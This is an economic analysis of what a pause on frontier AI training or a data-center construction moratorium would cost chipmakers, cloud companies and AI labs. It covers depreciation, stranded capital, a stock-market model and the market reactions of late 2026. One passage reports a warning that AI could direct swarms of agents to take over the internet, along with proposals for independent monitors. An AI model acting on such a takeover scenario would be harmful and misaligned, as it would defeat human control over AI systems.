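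The six-year estimate of how long the equipment lasts is disputed. Companies deduct the cost of equipment from their profits in yearly portions over its expected life, which is called depreciation. A company with $6 billion of chips would report a cost of $1 billion a year over six years, or $2 billion a year over three, so assuming a longer life raises its reported profits in the early years. Heatmap reports that the hyperscalers have all changed their accounting in ways that reduce depreciation, and that Barclays analysts were concerned enough to cut earnings estimates for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta by as much as 10%. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, suggests that a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, may cover its costs for only two to five years.

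The dispute matters because a pause could strand only the value that chips still have. Two years after the company bought its $6 billion of chips, they would be worth $4 billion on the six-year schedule and $2 billion on the three-year one. A pause at that point could therefore strand twice as much value if the companies, rather than the sceptics, are right about how long chips last.

Owners could use the same chips to run existing models or for scientific computing, or sell them. Heatmap describes the market value of a GPU as very uncertain, because Nvidia now releases better chips every year and heavy use wears out the old ones. It also says older chips would hold their value if demand for AI is as high as the industry expects. A frontier training pause that left inference growing quickly might do little harm to resale prices, but a full halt would leave almost no buyers.

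Owners can use the buildings for ordinary cloud computing and storage. A hyperscaler with millions of other customers could fill an empty hall more easily than a developer that had built a remote site for one AI lab. The building might need expensive changes, though, because cooling and wiring designed for one kind of computer may not suit another. Heatmap notes that tenants may buy chips and network equipment several times during a single lease.

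The layers are also worth more together than separately. According to The Business Times, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was worried in November 2025 about having chips he could not power. Likewise, an owner who sold the chips from a finished data center would be left with unused cooling and power equipment.

A grid connection may be the easiest part of a data center to reuse, because developers wait a long time for permission to draw large amounts of power. Heatmap suggests that governments could buy the rights to stranded connections and offer them to manufacturers. Manufacturers probably couldn't pay as much as a hyperscaler. Aluminum smelters and low-carbon steel plants would use enough electricity, but Heatmap doubts that either currently has a viable market in the United States.

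Power plants vary more in how easily they could be reused. Solar farms, batteries and the small gas plants that run during peak demand could serve other customers if a data center closed. Large gas plants next to a data center would be harder to reuse, because they are expensive to leave idle and sending their power to distant customers costs more. Utilities own many of these plants and may have their own ways of recovering the money.

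Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A factory that makes AI processors can also make processors for phones and laptops, though it might have to accept lower prices. Equipment that makes the specialized memory in AI chips, or joins that memory to the processor, has fewer other uses. Hyperscalers already pay for the factories through chip prices, so adding factory costs to chip costs would count some money twice. Cancelled orders should be considered separately, because they would leave a factory that had expanded to meet them with spare capacity.

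### A $10 billion campus

The following example splits the cost of a new $10 billion campus by layer. Servers and networking make up 65%, as in Alphabet's recent spending. The finer split is an assumption, and so are all the recoverable shares, which apply to an owner that has to give up the campus while the rest of the market is healthy.

| Layer | Cost ($ billion) | Assumed recoverable share | Recovered ($ billion) | Sunk ($ billion) |
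|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 5.5 | 50% | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Networking | 1.0 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Building, cooling and wiring | 2.4 | 25% | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Grid connection and on-site power | 0.9 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Land | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 43% | 4.30 | 5.70 |

The sunk total depends most on the assumed resale value of chips. If a pause pushed many owners to sell at once and they recovered only 25% of the cost of their chips, the total would rise to about $7.1 billion. If chips kept their price but the building were worthless, it would rise only to $6.3 billion.

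The owner would lose none of that $5.7 billion in a pause if it stayed and earned as much from inference as it had expected to earn from training.

The amount at stake also falls as the campus ages. If the servers and networking lose value evenly over six years, the building and power equipment over 20 years, and the land not at all, the campus would be worth about $6.3 billion after three years. If the servers and networking lasted only three years, it would be worth about $3 billion. A pause in 2029 could therefore strand much less of the equipment that companies bought in 2026 than a pause in 2027 could, but companies would have bought more equipment by then.

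If the 57% sunk share holds for the four hyperscalers' planned 2026 capex, a little over $400 billion of it would be unrecoverable. This is a rough estimate at best, because the companies also spend on things other than AI and the recoverable shares are guesses.

### What could be lost without a pause

Some of this capital may lose its value even if no government ever restricts AI. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in October that, by the end of 2030, companies could have over $3.5 trillion of AI spending exposed to impairment. An asset is impaired when it is worth less than the company's books show, and the company must then write it down. Other reports of the same research put the figure at $4 trillion.

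The $3.5 trillion and $4 trillion figures come from the same scenario and shouldn't be added together. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), which closely follows Gartner's announcement, reports $3.5 trillion of spending at risk by the end of 2030 and assets worth $4 trillion at risk through 2032. Both figures assume that companies keep investing at their current pace. Some journalists probably chose the $4 trillion figure because it is in the title of the longer report behind the announcement.

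Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of AI capex worldwide from 2025 through 2030, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). To cover that spending, their financing costs and a 12% return, data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030. Gartner expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, partly because much of the money customers spend on AI will go to companies that don't own data centers. The $4.9 trillion gap is a shortfall in revenue, not a third estimate of write-downs.

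The eventual losses would probably be smaller than $3.5 trillion. Chips that a company buys in 2030 will have had almost no time to earn anything by the end of that year, and buildings will have decades of use left. Gartner thinks owners might reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, but an owner earning only 6% might not have to write anything down. Money "exposed" to impairment is money a company could lose, and Gartner doesn't predict that all of it will be lost.

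Current revenue suggests that the risk is real. According to The Business Times, Microsoft and Amazon, the only hyperscalers that disclose AI revenue, together earn $60 billion to $70 billion a year from AI and will spend around $400 billion on capex in 2026. Depreciation on $400 billion over six years is about $67 billion a year, which would use up roughly all of that revenue before the companies paid for electricity. This comparison slightly overstates the risk, since some of the capex serves other businesses and the revenue is growing fast. Amazon thinks its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Investors were less confident in October, when AI companies' shares and bonds fell sharply even though there was no AI pause.

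The cost of a pause is only what it adds to these losses. If the $10 billion campus would be worth $6 billion in 2028 without a pause and $4 billion with one, the pause costs its owner $2 billion. The other $4 billion of the loss comes from ordinary wear, competition and perhaps overbuilding.

A pause might even prevent some of the losses in Gartner's scenario. About $6 trillion of the spending in its forecast falls between 2027 and 2030, so companies haven't spent it yet. If a pause in 2028 persuaded them to buy fewer chips, they would keep money they might otherwise have wasted. The companies probably won't see it that way, because they expect the spending to pay off, and their own forecasts will determine how hard they lobby.

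## How much value would a pause destroy?

A pause would affect companies that own computing capacity differently from companies that sell new capacity. Owners, such as hyperscalers with finished data centers, earn money from machines already running. Sellers, such as chipmakers, makers of power equipment and construction firms, earn money only when somebody expands or replaces capacity.

| Kind of pause | Owners of existing capacity | Sellers of new capacity |
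|---|---|---|
| Frontier training pause | Lose training work. Prices fall unless inference fills the machines, but fewer new chips may arrive to compete with theirs | Lose orders for giant training clusters and keep some orders for inference |
| Construction moratorium | Probably gain, because customers have fewer alternatives | Lose orders for new sites, unless developers build elsewhere. Chipmakers can still sell replacements for existing buildings |
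| Full halt | Lose most of their earnings, and may switch machines off | Lose nearly all their orders |

Chipmakers can lose most of their sales in a pause even if every existing chip stays in use. Suppose the industry runs 100 chips and buys 60 a year, 20 to replace worn-out chips and 40 to grow. If a pause stopped the growth, owners would still have 100 chips earning money, but chipmakers would sell only 20 a year, a fall of two-thirds. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Sales of new equipment depend on how fast use of that equipment is growing, so sales can fall when that growth merely slows.

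Some companies, such as neoclouds, own chips that already earn rent, but their shareholders may have paid mainly for the data centers the companies plan to build next.

### What a pause does to the price of computing

In the report's first example, a pause halved the price of computing for five years, so the cluster lost two-thirds of its quasi-rent. That example left out that computing gets cheaper every year even without a pause, as owners install newer chips that do the same work for less.

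Suppose instead that a $10 billion cluster earns $3.5 billion in its first year and that its earnings would normally fall by 20% a year. A training pause begins on the day the cluster opens and immediately cuts the price of computing by 30%. The cluster's later earnings then depend on whether newer chips keep arriving.

| Earnings ($ billion) | No pause | Pause, then flat prices | Pause, prices still falling 20% a year |
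|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.50 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Year 2 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| Year 3 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.57 |
| Year 4 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 1.25 |
| Year 5 | 1.43 | 2.45 | 1.00 |
| Total | 11.8 | 12.3 | 8.2 |

If nobody installs newer chips, prices stay flat and the owner ends up $0.5 billion better off than without a pause. If prices keep falling, the owner ends up $3.5 billion worse off. With flat prices, the owner breaks even when the initial cut is about 33%, since five years at $2.35 billion come to $11.8 billion, the same as without a pause. Electricity and staff would cost about the same in all three cases, so they don't change the comparison.

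These totals are undiscounted, which makes the pause look better for the owner than it is, because its advantage comes late. Discounted at 10%, the flat case and the no-pause case are both worth about $9.3 billion today, so the owner's gain disappears.

If the pause lasted two years and prices then went straight to their no-pause level, the cluster would earn $10.4 billion. That is $1.4 billion less than with no pause, because the owner would have taken the price cut but missed the years without new competitors. At the end of the second year, the cluster would earn $7.4 billion from then on if the pause continued for three more years and $5.5 billion if it ended immediately. An owner who had fought the pause at the start could therefore have a reason to prolong it.

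Prices probably wouldn't stay flat at first. A pause on frontier training wouldn't stop anyone from installing chips for inference. Hyperscalers have already ordered a great many chips, and those ordered before the pause would keep arriving for a year or more. Owners would find it hard to raise prices until deliveries slowed.

### How much work would inference have to replace?

The 30% cut is an assumption. The real figure would depend on how much computing goes into training rather than inference, which AI companies rarely publish, so it makes sense to try several shares.

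Suppose computing capacity is fixed, a pause cuts training by 90%, and owners lower their prices until inference customers use all the machines that training has freed. How far prices fall depends on how strongly customers respond. If they are fairly unresponsive, halving the price doubles their use, so their total spending doesn't change. If they are responsive, halving the price quadruples their use.

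| Share of computing used for training | Growth in inference needed to fill the machines | Price cut, unresponsive customers | Price cut, responsive customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 23% | 12% |
| 40% | 60% | 38% | 21% |
| 60% | 135% | 57% | 35% |

If training uses 25% of computing, the price cut stays well below the 33% at which an owner would lose money in the flat case. If training uses 60%, the cut exceeds 33% even when customers are responsive. Estimates of the loss that don't state a training share omit one of the most important numbers.

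Inference is also growing. If it grew by 60% a year, one year's growth would fill the machines that training left idle in the 40% case, without any price cut. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* expected current models to keep serving customers during a pause, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought growth would hardly slow.

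MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. Their paper, *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, notes that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. This suggests a training halt would cost little revenue in the near term. But they doubt that the use of AI will keep rising as fast as it has. Companies are switching to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Goldman Sachs has barred staff who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools. If inference grew slowly, data-center owners would need deep price cuts to fill their machines. The Fable 5 figure is also a weak guide to the effects of a long pause, since customers may avoid the model only because of its price.

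### McCluskey's estimate

McCluskey's model on Bayesian Investor covers the whole stock market, not just data centers. It considers a two-year pause that slows AI progress to a fifth of normal speed. He assumes that investors are mostly rational, that they briefly overreact because some have to sell shares they bought with borrowed money, and that share prices before the pause aren't a bubble.

| Group | Value before the pause ($ trillion) | Immediate change | Change after one year |
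|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | 3 | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductor companies | 8 | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Companies that sell AI applications | 4 | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers, including Oracle | 22 | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 35 | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Whole S&P 500 | 72 | −27.8% | −17.6% |

A pause would immediately destroy about $20 trillion in value. Companies outside AI would lose $4.2 trillion of this but recover nearly all of their loss within a year. One reason is that interest rates in 2029 are forecast to be roughly 7% with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation, because companies would borrow less to build during a pause. Lower interest rates make future profits worth more today.

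McCluskey also reran the model with different assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Range tried | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much of AI's value needs new frontier training | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Yearly growth in available computing | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% |
| Speed of AI progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% |
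| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% |

The length of the pause barely affects the loss. A pause four times as long lowers the S&P 500 by only another 2.1 percentage points, and the hyperscalers by another 3. If the loss came from idle machines, it should grow much faster. In Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's formula, a data center worth 100 loses about 4 if its owner expects the bad spell to last one year on average, and about 11 if the owner expects four years.

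In McCluskey's model, the loss comes instead from missed growth, and existing data centers stay fairly busy. Revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry falls only 2%, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, the first year of the pause. It then grows by a third in 2029, while the pause is still in force. Without a pause, revenue would have reached $1.5 trillion in 2028.

The revenue gap keeps widening after the pause ends because McCluskey assumes that regulation then holds AI progress to half its unrestricted speed. By 2040, revenue is $26 trillion a year instead of $201 trillion. About 70% of the revenue the industry loses between 2028 and 2040 falls in the last three years, by which time owners would have replaced the chips they had in 2028. McCluskey estimates the lost revenue at $112 trillion in today's money, and the two years of the pause account for less than 2%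 of that.

The amounts in the previous section support the same conclusion. The hyperscalers lose $7.5 trillion of market value when the pause is announced, about ten times what the four largest plan to spend on capex in 2026. Even if every asset they bought in 2026 and 2027 became worthless, that would explain only about a quarter of the loss.

This counts against the claim that sunk capital would drive opposition to a pause. If McCluskey is right, the hyperscalers would have far more to protect in their future business than in their existing buildings and chips, and they would still have that business to protect after the chips wore out.

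His results depend on a very optimistic forecast for AI without a pause. The forecast revenue of $201 trillion in 2040 is more than the world economy produces in a year today, and he assumes economic growth would reach 30% a year by then. He presents this mainly as a guess at what investors will believe in 2028. If they expect less, they will lose less from a pause. The model also yields an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, more than eleven times the value he gives the entire S&P 500, so the 27.8% fall must rely on a further step that scales the loss down.

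McCluskey's results also don't isolate the effect of a pause, because even his mildest case includes regulation that permanently slows AI progress to 75% of its normal speed. If the trend across his three cases continued in a straight line, a pause followed by a return to full speed would still cut the S&P 500 by about 21%. Most of the loss would then come from the pause and the panic around it, because an industry that restarts from a lower level and doesn't catch up earns less in every later year. But the straight line is a guess, and companies that kept improving their methods during the pause might catch up quickly.

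### How investors reacted on September 14

Stock markets provide some evidence on who investors think would lose from a pause. On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must slow the development of the most advanced systems to keep AI from slipping beyond human control. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, safety standards agreed among democracies, and ways to make sure that Chinese companies complied too. Anthropic immediately committed to the monitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call for a slowdown.

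Chipmakers' shares fell sharply when trading resumed on Monday. *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026) reports closing losses of 3.4% for Nvidia, 4.4% for AMD, 4.8% for Broadcom, 5.6% for Intel and 7.3% for Marvell. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 5.9%. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%, and more of its companies rose than fell.

Several of the largest chip buyers rose while chipmakers fell. Late that morning, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta roughly 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Investors reasoned that hyperscalers could spend less on new data centers. The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted until the close, since both belong to the communication services sector, which closed up 2.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Microsoft's closing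 price is harder to infer because it belongs to the technology sector, which closed down 1.7% largely because chipmakers fell.

Other bad news arrived on the same day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel in the morning because of fighting in the Middle East, and closed at $105.68. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders thought the Federal Reserve was about 90% likely to raise its own rate that Wednesday. Higher interest rates hurt companies that borrow heavily or expect most of their profits far in the future, which describes neoclouds and much of the AI industry. The chip index was also still up 57% for the year after Monday's fall, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), so investors had large gains to collect by selling chip shares.

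Oil and interest rates can explain why the market fell, but not easily why some technology shares rose. Adobe gained 5.3%, Intuit 5.5% and Autodesk 7.8%. These software companies had lost value earlier because investors feared that AI products would undercut them, so a slower AI industry was good news for them. SoftBank fell 10.7% in Tokyo, but partly for a separate reason. Altman had just postponed OpenAI's initial public offering, from which SoftBank expected a large payout.

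McCluskey's model fits only part of this. If Amodei's essay had made such a pause more likely, each group of shares should have fallen in proportion to its loss in the model. The chip index's fall would imply that investors thought a pause had become about 10 percentage points more likely, since a tenth of the model's 56% loss for chipmakers is a little under 6%. The hyperscalers should then have fallen by about 3.5% and the S&P 500 by nearly 3%. The model correctly predicts that chipmakers would lose more than hyperscalers, but it also predicts losses for every hyperscaler.

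Investors may have been picturing something much milder than McCluskey's pause. Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reports that Bank of America analysts noted the industry's leaders weren't asking for a full pause, and that Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears for the technology sector "overblown". Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that the labs weren't really slowing down until they announced a moratorium on training. Choosing to buy fewer chips could raise hyperscalers' profits, but a law that stopped them from training for two years and then set permanent limits might not.

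The fall was also brief. By October 6 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, had reached a record close at least 3% above its September 14 level.

### The fall after the midterm elections

A larger fall followed the midterm elections of November 3, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Several of their candidates had campaigned against the rapid growth of data centers, so investors were thinking mostly about limits on construction. The fall is therefore better evidence of the effect of a construction moratorium than of a training pause.

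On November 4, the day after the vote, the market split as it had in September. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress* reported that Microsoft had risen 6.7%, more than any other hyperscaler, and that Hut 8, a data center operator, had fallen 23%. On November 5 nearly everything connected with AI fell, including the hyperscalers. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026) reported a $3 trillion loss for companies in the S&P 500.

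The following table adds the two days together.

| Shares or index | November 4 | November 5 | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% | +3.8% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2.2% | +0.9% |
| Meta | +1.4% | −4.0% | −2.7% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12.2% |
| Chip index | −3.1% | about −12% | about −15% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.8% |

The hyperscalers' fall on November 5 partly reversed a large gain from the day before, and Amazon and Alphabet ended the day worth more than before the election. Chipmakers lost about a seventh of their value over the two days. The two-day result looks more like September 14 than you would expect from the headlines about November 5, although Meta lost almost as much as the S&P 500.

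A moratorium can lower the value of neoclouds, even those with running data centers that should benefit from a shortage. CoreWeave's shares fell 9.8% on November 5, and those of the data center operators IREN and Applied Digital fell more than 14%. Investors evidently valued these companies for what they planned to build, and feared that delays would strain the finances of those that had borrowed to grow.

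The confounders are strong here too. On November 4, Brent crude oil dropped about 10% because investors hoped the election would bring a quicker end to the war with Iran. That probably helped Amazon, which spends heavily on deliveries. Long-term government bond yields also fell, which tends to help share prices. According to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*, oil rebounded by 2.6% on November 5. Two Federal Reserve officials hinted at further interest rate rises that day, and the chipmaker Qualcomm fell 9.5% after its smartphone chip sales missed analysts' estimates. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* (2026) also cites profit-taking after the previous day's rally.

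The likely new limits on construction don't seem large enough to explain a $3 trillion loss. UBS analysts, quoted in CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*, estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk. If hyperscalers planned to spend $1.2 trillion that year, roughly what Bank of America expects for 2027, and cancelled 30% of it, their suppliers would lose $360 billion of sales, only part of which would have been profit. Some projects would probably move instead, since a strategist at Citadel Securities, cited in Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, expected developers to shift at least some to friendlier states, with delays and higher costs. Investors could still have feared restrictions that lasted well beyond 2028, which would cost suppliers much more.

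### Regulation or weak revenue?

People who want less regulation have an interest in blaming the November fall on the election. President Trump did so the same day. If he is right, the fall indicates what a pause would do to share prices and gives the industry a powerful argument against one.

MacCarthy and Klaus call that account a "rewriting of history". They argue that investors had already realized AI revenue was unlikely to match the scale of AI investment. They cite Gartner's October warning about this gap and note that CoreWeave's shares fell 17% the following week, with similar declines at Nebius and IREN. The dates support them, since the chip index had peaked in June and the Nasdaq on October 6. By the day before the vote, the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was already more than 10% below its high.

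One weakness in their timing argument is that investors can sell before an election if they expect the result to hurt shares. The Straits Times' *US stocks surge as US midterm results drive oil down* reported that disappointing technology earnings had weighed on shares before the vote, amid concern that a Democratic Congress would scrutinize the AI buildout more closely. Concern about regulation could therefore have contributed to the October sell-off.

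Politics alone doesn't easily explain why AI shares had their worst day on November 5. Investors already knew on November 4 that Democrats had won, and no government had announced a new restriction. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for data centers, but they may also have used the previous day's rally to sell expensive shares.

The best evidence that regulation mattered comes from November 4, when data center operators lost as much as 23% even though the S&P 500 rose and oil and long-term interest rates fell. The general news that day doesn't explain why companies that build data centers fell so far while companies that pay for them rose. The difference shows that investors expected construction limits to move money from one part of the industry to another, but it is much weaker evidence of how much value the limits would destroy overall.

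Other analysts combine the two explanations. Martin describes the election as a possible trigger for a market that was already fragile because of heavy debt, doubtful revenue and AI companies' investments in one another. Steve Sostick of Interactive Brokers thought the midterms "really turned the tide", according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), but he also said that investors had begun to question whether companies were spending wisely. Weak revenue would make regulation more damaging to a company that needed to finish a data center quickly to repay its lenders.

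By late November the election explained even less of the fall in share prices. Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal. The Nasdaq fell 10% in the week that ended on November 20, its worst since March 2020, and WXXI News' *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) also listed the Federal Reserve's September rate rise among the causes. By November 25 the chip index had lost more than 43% since June, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). That is most of the 56% that McCluskey expected from a pause, even though there had been no pause. If share prices stayed that low, a pause in 2028 would destroy much less value than his model assumes.

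Some of the loss has since reversed. The S&P 500 closed at 7,404 on December 1, up from 7,354 on November 5 (The Business Times, *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies*, 2026), even though the same Democratic majorities were still due to take over in January. Nvidia remained about 34% below its October high.

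## Would chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs take the same side?

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive attacked the idea, the heads of several AI labs backed it, and the large cloud companies disagreed with one another. This split was partly due to how each group earns its money, but probably more to how mild the proposals were. A pause strict enough to stop AI labs from paying their bills would hurt all three groups and probably unite them.

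### Chipmakers need new orders

A training pause and a construction moratorium would both hurt chipmakers, because they depend on new orders. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia earned 93% of its revenue from data centers ($107.6 billion of $115.8 billion).

Nvidia leaves manufacturing to other companies, but its large commitments to buy from them can act like sunk capital. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put its supply commitments at $95.2 billion in January 2026. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026), and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory chips.

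The products that Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion, so its $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of sales at that pace. If a pause cut its sales by two-thirds, as in the earlier example of an industry that stops growing, they would cover about ten years, and memory made for today's processors would be obsolete long before then.

Nvidia also guaranteed OpenAI's rent at a campus in Ohio and in return became the campus's exclusive chip supplier, as Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*. ABC Color reports that the guarantee covers nine buildings and takes effect as each one is finished, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. A construction moratorium could therefore prevent the guarantee from taking effect, though Nvidia would also lose the chip sales. A training pause that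 began after the buildings opened could be worse for Nvidia, because OpenAI might stop paying the rent Nvidia guaranteed.

Future sales still matter more to Nvidia than these commitments. Its operating profit in the October quarter was $77.5 billion. If revenue fell by two-thirds and research and administrative costs didn't change, operating profit would fall to about $20 billion a quarter, or roughly $230 billion less a year. Two such years would cost Nvidia more than all of its supply commitments, some of which it could probably renegotiate.

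A pause on frontier training might reduce Nvidia's sales by much less than two-thirds. Fortune (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected AI labs to provide about a quarter of next year's business. She called Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", meaning that other customers could use the equipment if a lab changed its plans. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November she raised her forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. If labs account for a quarter of that revenue, Nvidia could lose all of them and still grow by about 31%. This calculation understates Nvidia's exposure, because cloud companies also buy chips to rent to labs.

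About half of Nvidia's data-center business comes from customers other than hyperscalers, according to Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business* (2026). Some can't buy Nvidia's equipment without its financial backing, so Nvidia would be relying on some of its weakest customers just as lenders became more cautious.

Other companies in the supply chain are less exposed than Nvidia. Memory makers such as SK Hynix and Micron can pass some of the risk to their customers through multi-year contracts, as long as those customers can pay. TSMC can switch some of its capacity to other processors. AMD and Broadcom design AI chips and would also lose orders, but AMD sells processors for personal computers and game consoles too, and Broadcom sells business software. All of these companies benefit from AI chip sales, but none has quite as much reason as Nvidia to lead a campaign.

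### Who speaks for Nvidia now?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the labs' warnings in a CBS interview in September. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and called the predictions "irresponsible". He accepted that AI safety concerns were legitimate, but thought companies should deal with them through better engineering and under existing laws. "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should," he said. He also told President Trump that the president "saw through" the warnings, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*.

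Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that a few weeks earlier Huang had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina treats the change as a hardening of his position, but the two statements are consistent if Huang was thinking about chip orders. If one lab slows down, its rivals may buy the chips it would have bought, but if all the labs slow down together, Nvidia has nobody else to sell them to. Huang may equally have changed his tone because Amodei's warnings were more alarming than anything the labs had said in August.

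Huang no longer speaks for Nvidia, which announced on November 12 that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Kress is interim chief executive while the board, chaired by Harvey Jones, looks for a permanent successor. Jones has ruled out reinstating Huang, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Kress told analysts on November 17 that it was "business as usual at Nvidia", and Wheatley describes her as keeping mostly to the numbers.

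Nvidia has as much reason to oppose a pause as it did before Huang left, but it has lost a spokesman who could make its case to the president personally. If the next chief executive also opposes a pause, that will suggest Huang was expressing the company's interest as well as his own opinion.

### Cloud companies could stop building

Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst who doubted in September that the labs were really slowing down, thinks a slowdown would do hyperscalers little harm. He told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep adding data centers to meet demand as long as AI keeps improving quickly. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on the capacity they have. Their revenue could keep rising while their capital expenditure fell, leaving them with more cash. Luria compares this to Amazon building fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which raised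 its cash flow because it kept using the ones it had.

How much cash a company could save by not expanding depends on how long its servers last. Suppose a cloud company owns $300 billion of servers and buys another $130 billion every year. If servers last six years, replacing worn-out ones costs $50 billion a year, so the company could save $80 billion a year. If they last three years, replacements cost $100 billion a year and it could save only $30 billion. It could save more by not replacing old servers, but then its capacity would shrink. Amazon didn't have this problem with its warehouses after the pandemic, because warehouses last for decades.

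Luria's argument also depends on customers keeping the existing servers busy, and some evidence suggests they would. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Kress's claim that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She also said that rental rates for a newer chip, the Blackwell Ultra B300, had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Kress has an interest in persuading buyers that chips hold their value, and the doubled rate may apply to only a few contracts. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, agreed that cloud companies were earning more from the chips than most people would have expected, but said nobody knows how long this will last.

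The analyst Paul Kedrosky makes a different argument, about restrictions on construction. He thinks a political backlash against data centers "might save [AI companies] from themselves". MacCarthy and Klaus illustrate this with an industry that plans to build 1,000 new data centers but could support only 100. A backlash that stopped some of the other 900 would keep the companies from wasting money on them.

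Luria's case for companies doing well under restrictions depends on customers wanting all the computing that already exists, while Kedrosky's depends on customers not wanting all the computing that companies plan to build. Both can be right if current capacity roughly matches demand and planned capacity exceeds it. If there is already too much capacity, cloud companies would make little profit from it. If demand would have filled the planned data centers, restrictions would cost the companies profits.

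Cloud companies could stop building without a law, but they continue partly because each one fears that its rivals will take its customers if it stops. A pause that applied to everyone would remove that fear, so companies could gain from a restriction that none of them would adopt alone. Still, companies rarely ask the government to stop them from investing, and hyperscalers that believe their own forecasts won't think they need protection from overbuilding.

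### Why cloud companies might fight a pause anyway

Luria's argument is weakest where the cloud companies' customers are AI labs, which account for a large part of their backlog of signed contracts. Oracle is the most exposed, since OpenAI's contract equals about 45% of its backlog. OpenAI depends on investors who expect it to grow. If a long training pause made them unwilling to invest more, Oracle could lose its largest customer and still owe rent on the data centers it leased.

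Some cloud companies also own stakes in AI labs. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have stakes in Anthropic. A pause that lowered the labs' value would make these stakes worth less, even if the cloud businesses did well.

Alphabet also sells chips, which gives it another reason to prefer growth. Google's tensor processing units compete with Nvidia's products, and Observer reports that sales of these units contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter. To that extent, Alphabet would lose from a pause in the same way as Nvidia.

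A cloud company that expected Chinese competitors to ignore a pause would also have reason to oppose it, even without data centers to protect. Dan Ives, a technology analyst whom Roytburg quotes, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, other developers would use the time to close the gap. He added that China was not slowing down, and the Chinese lab Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

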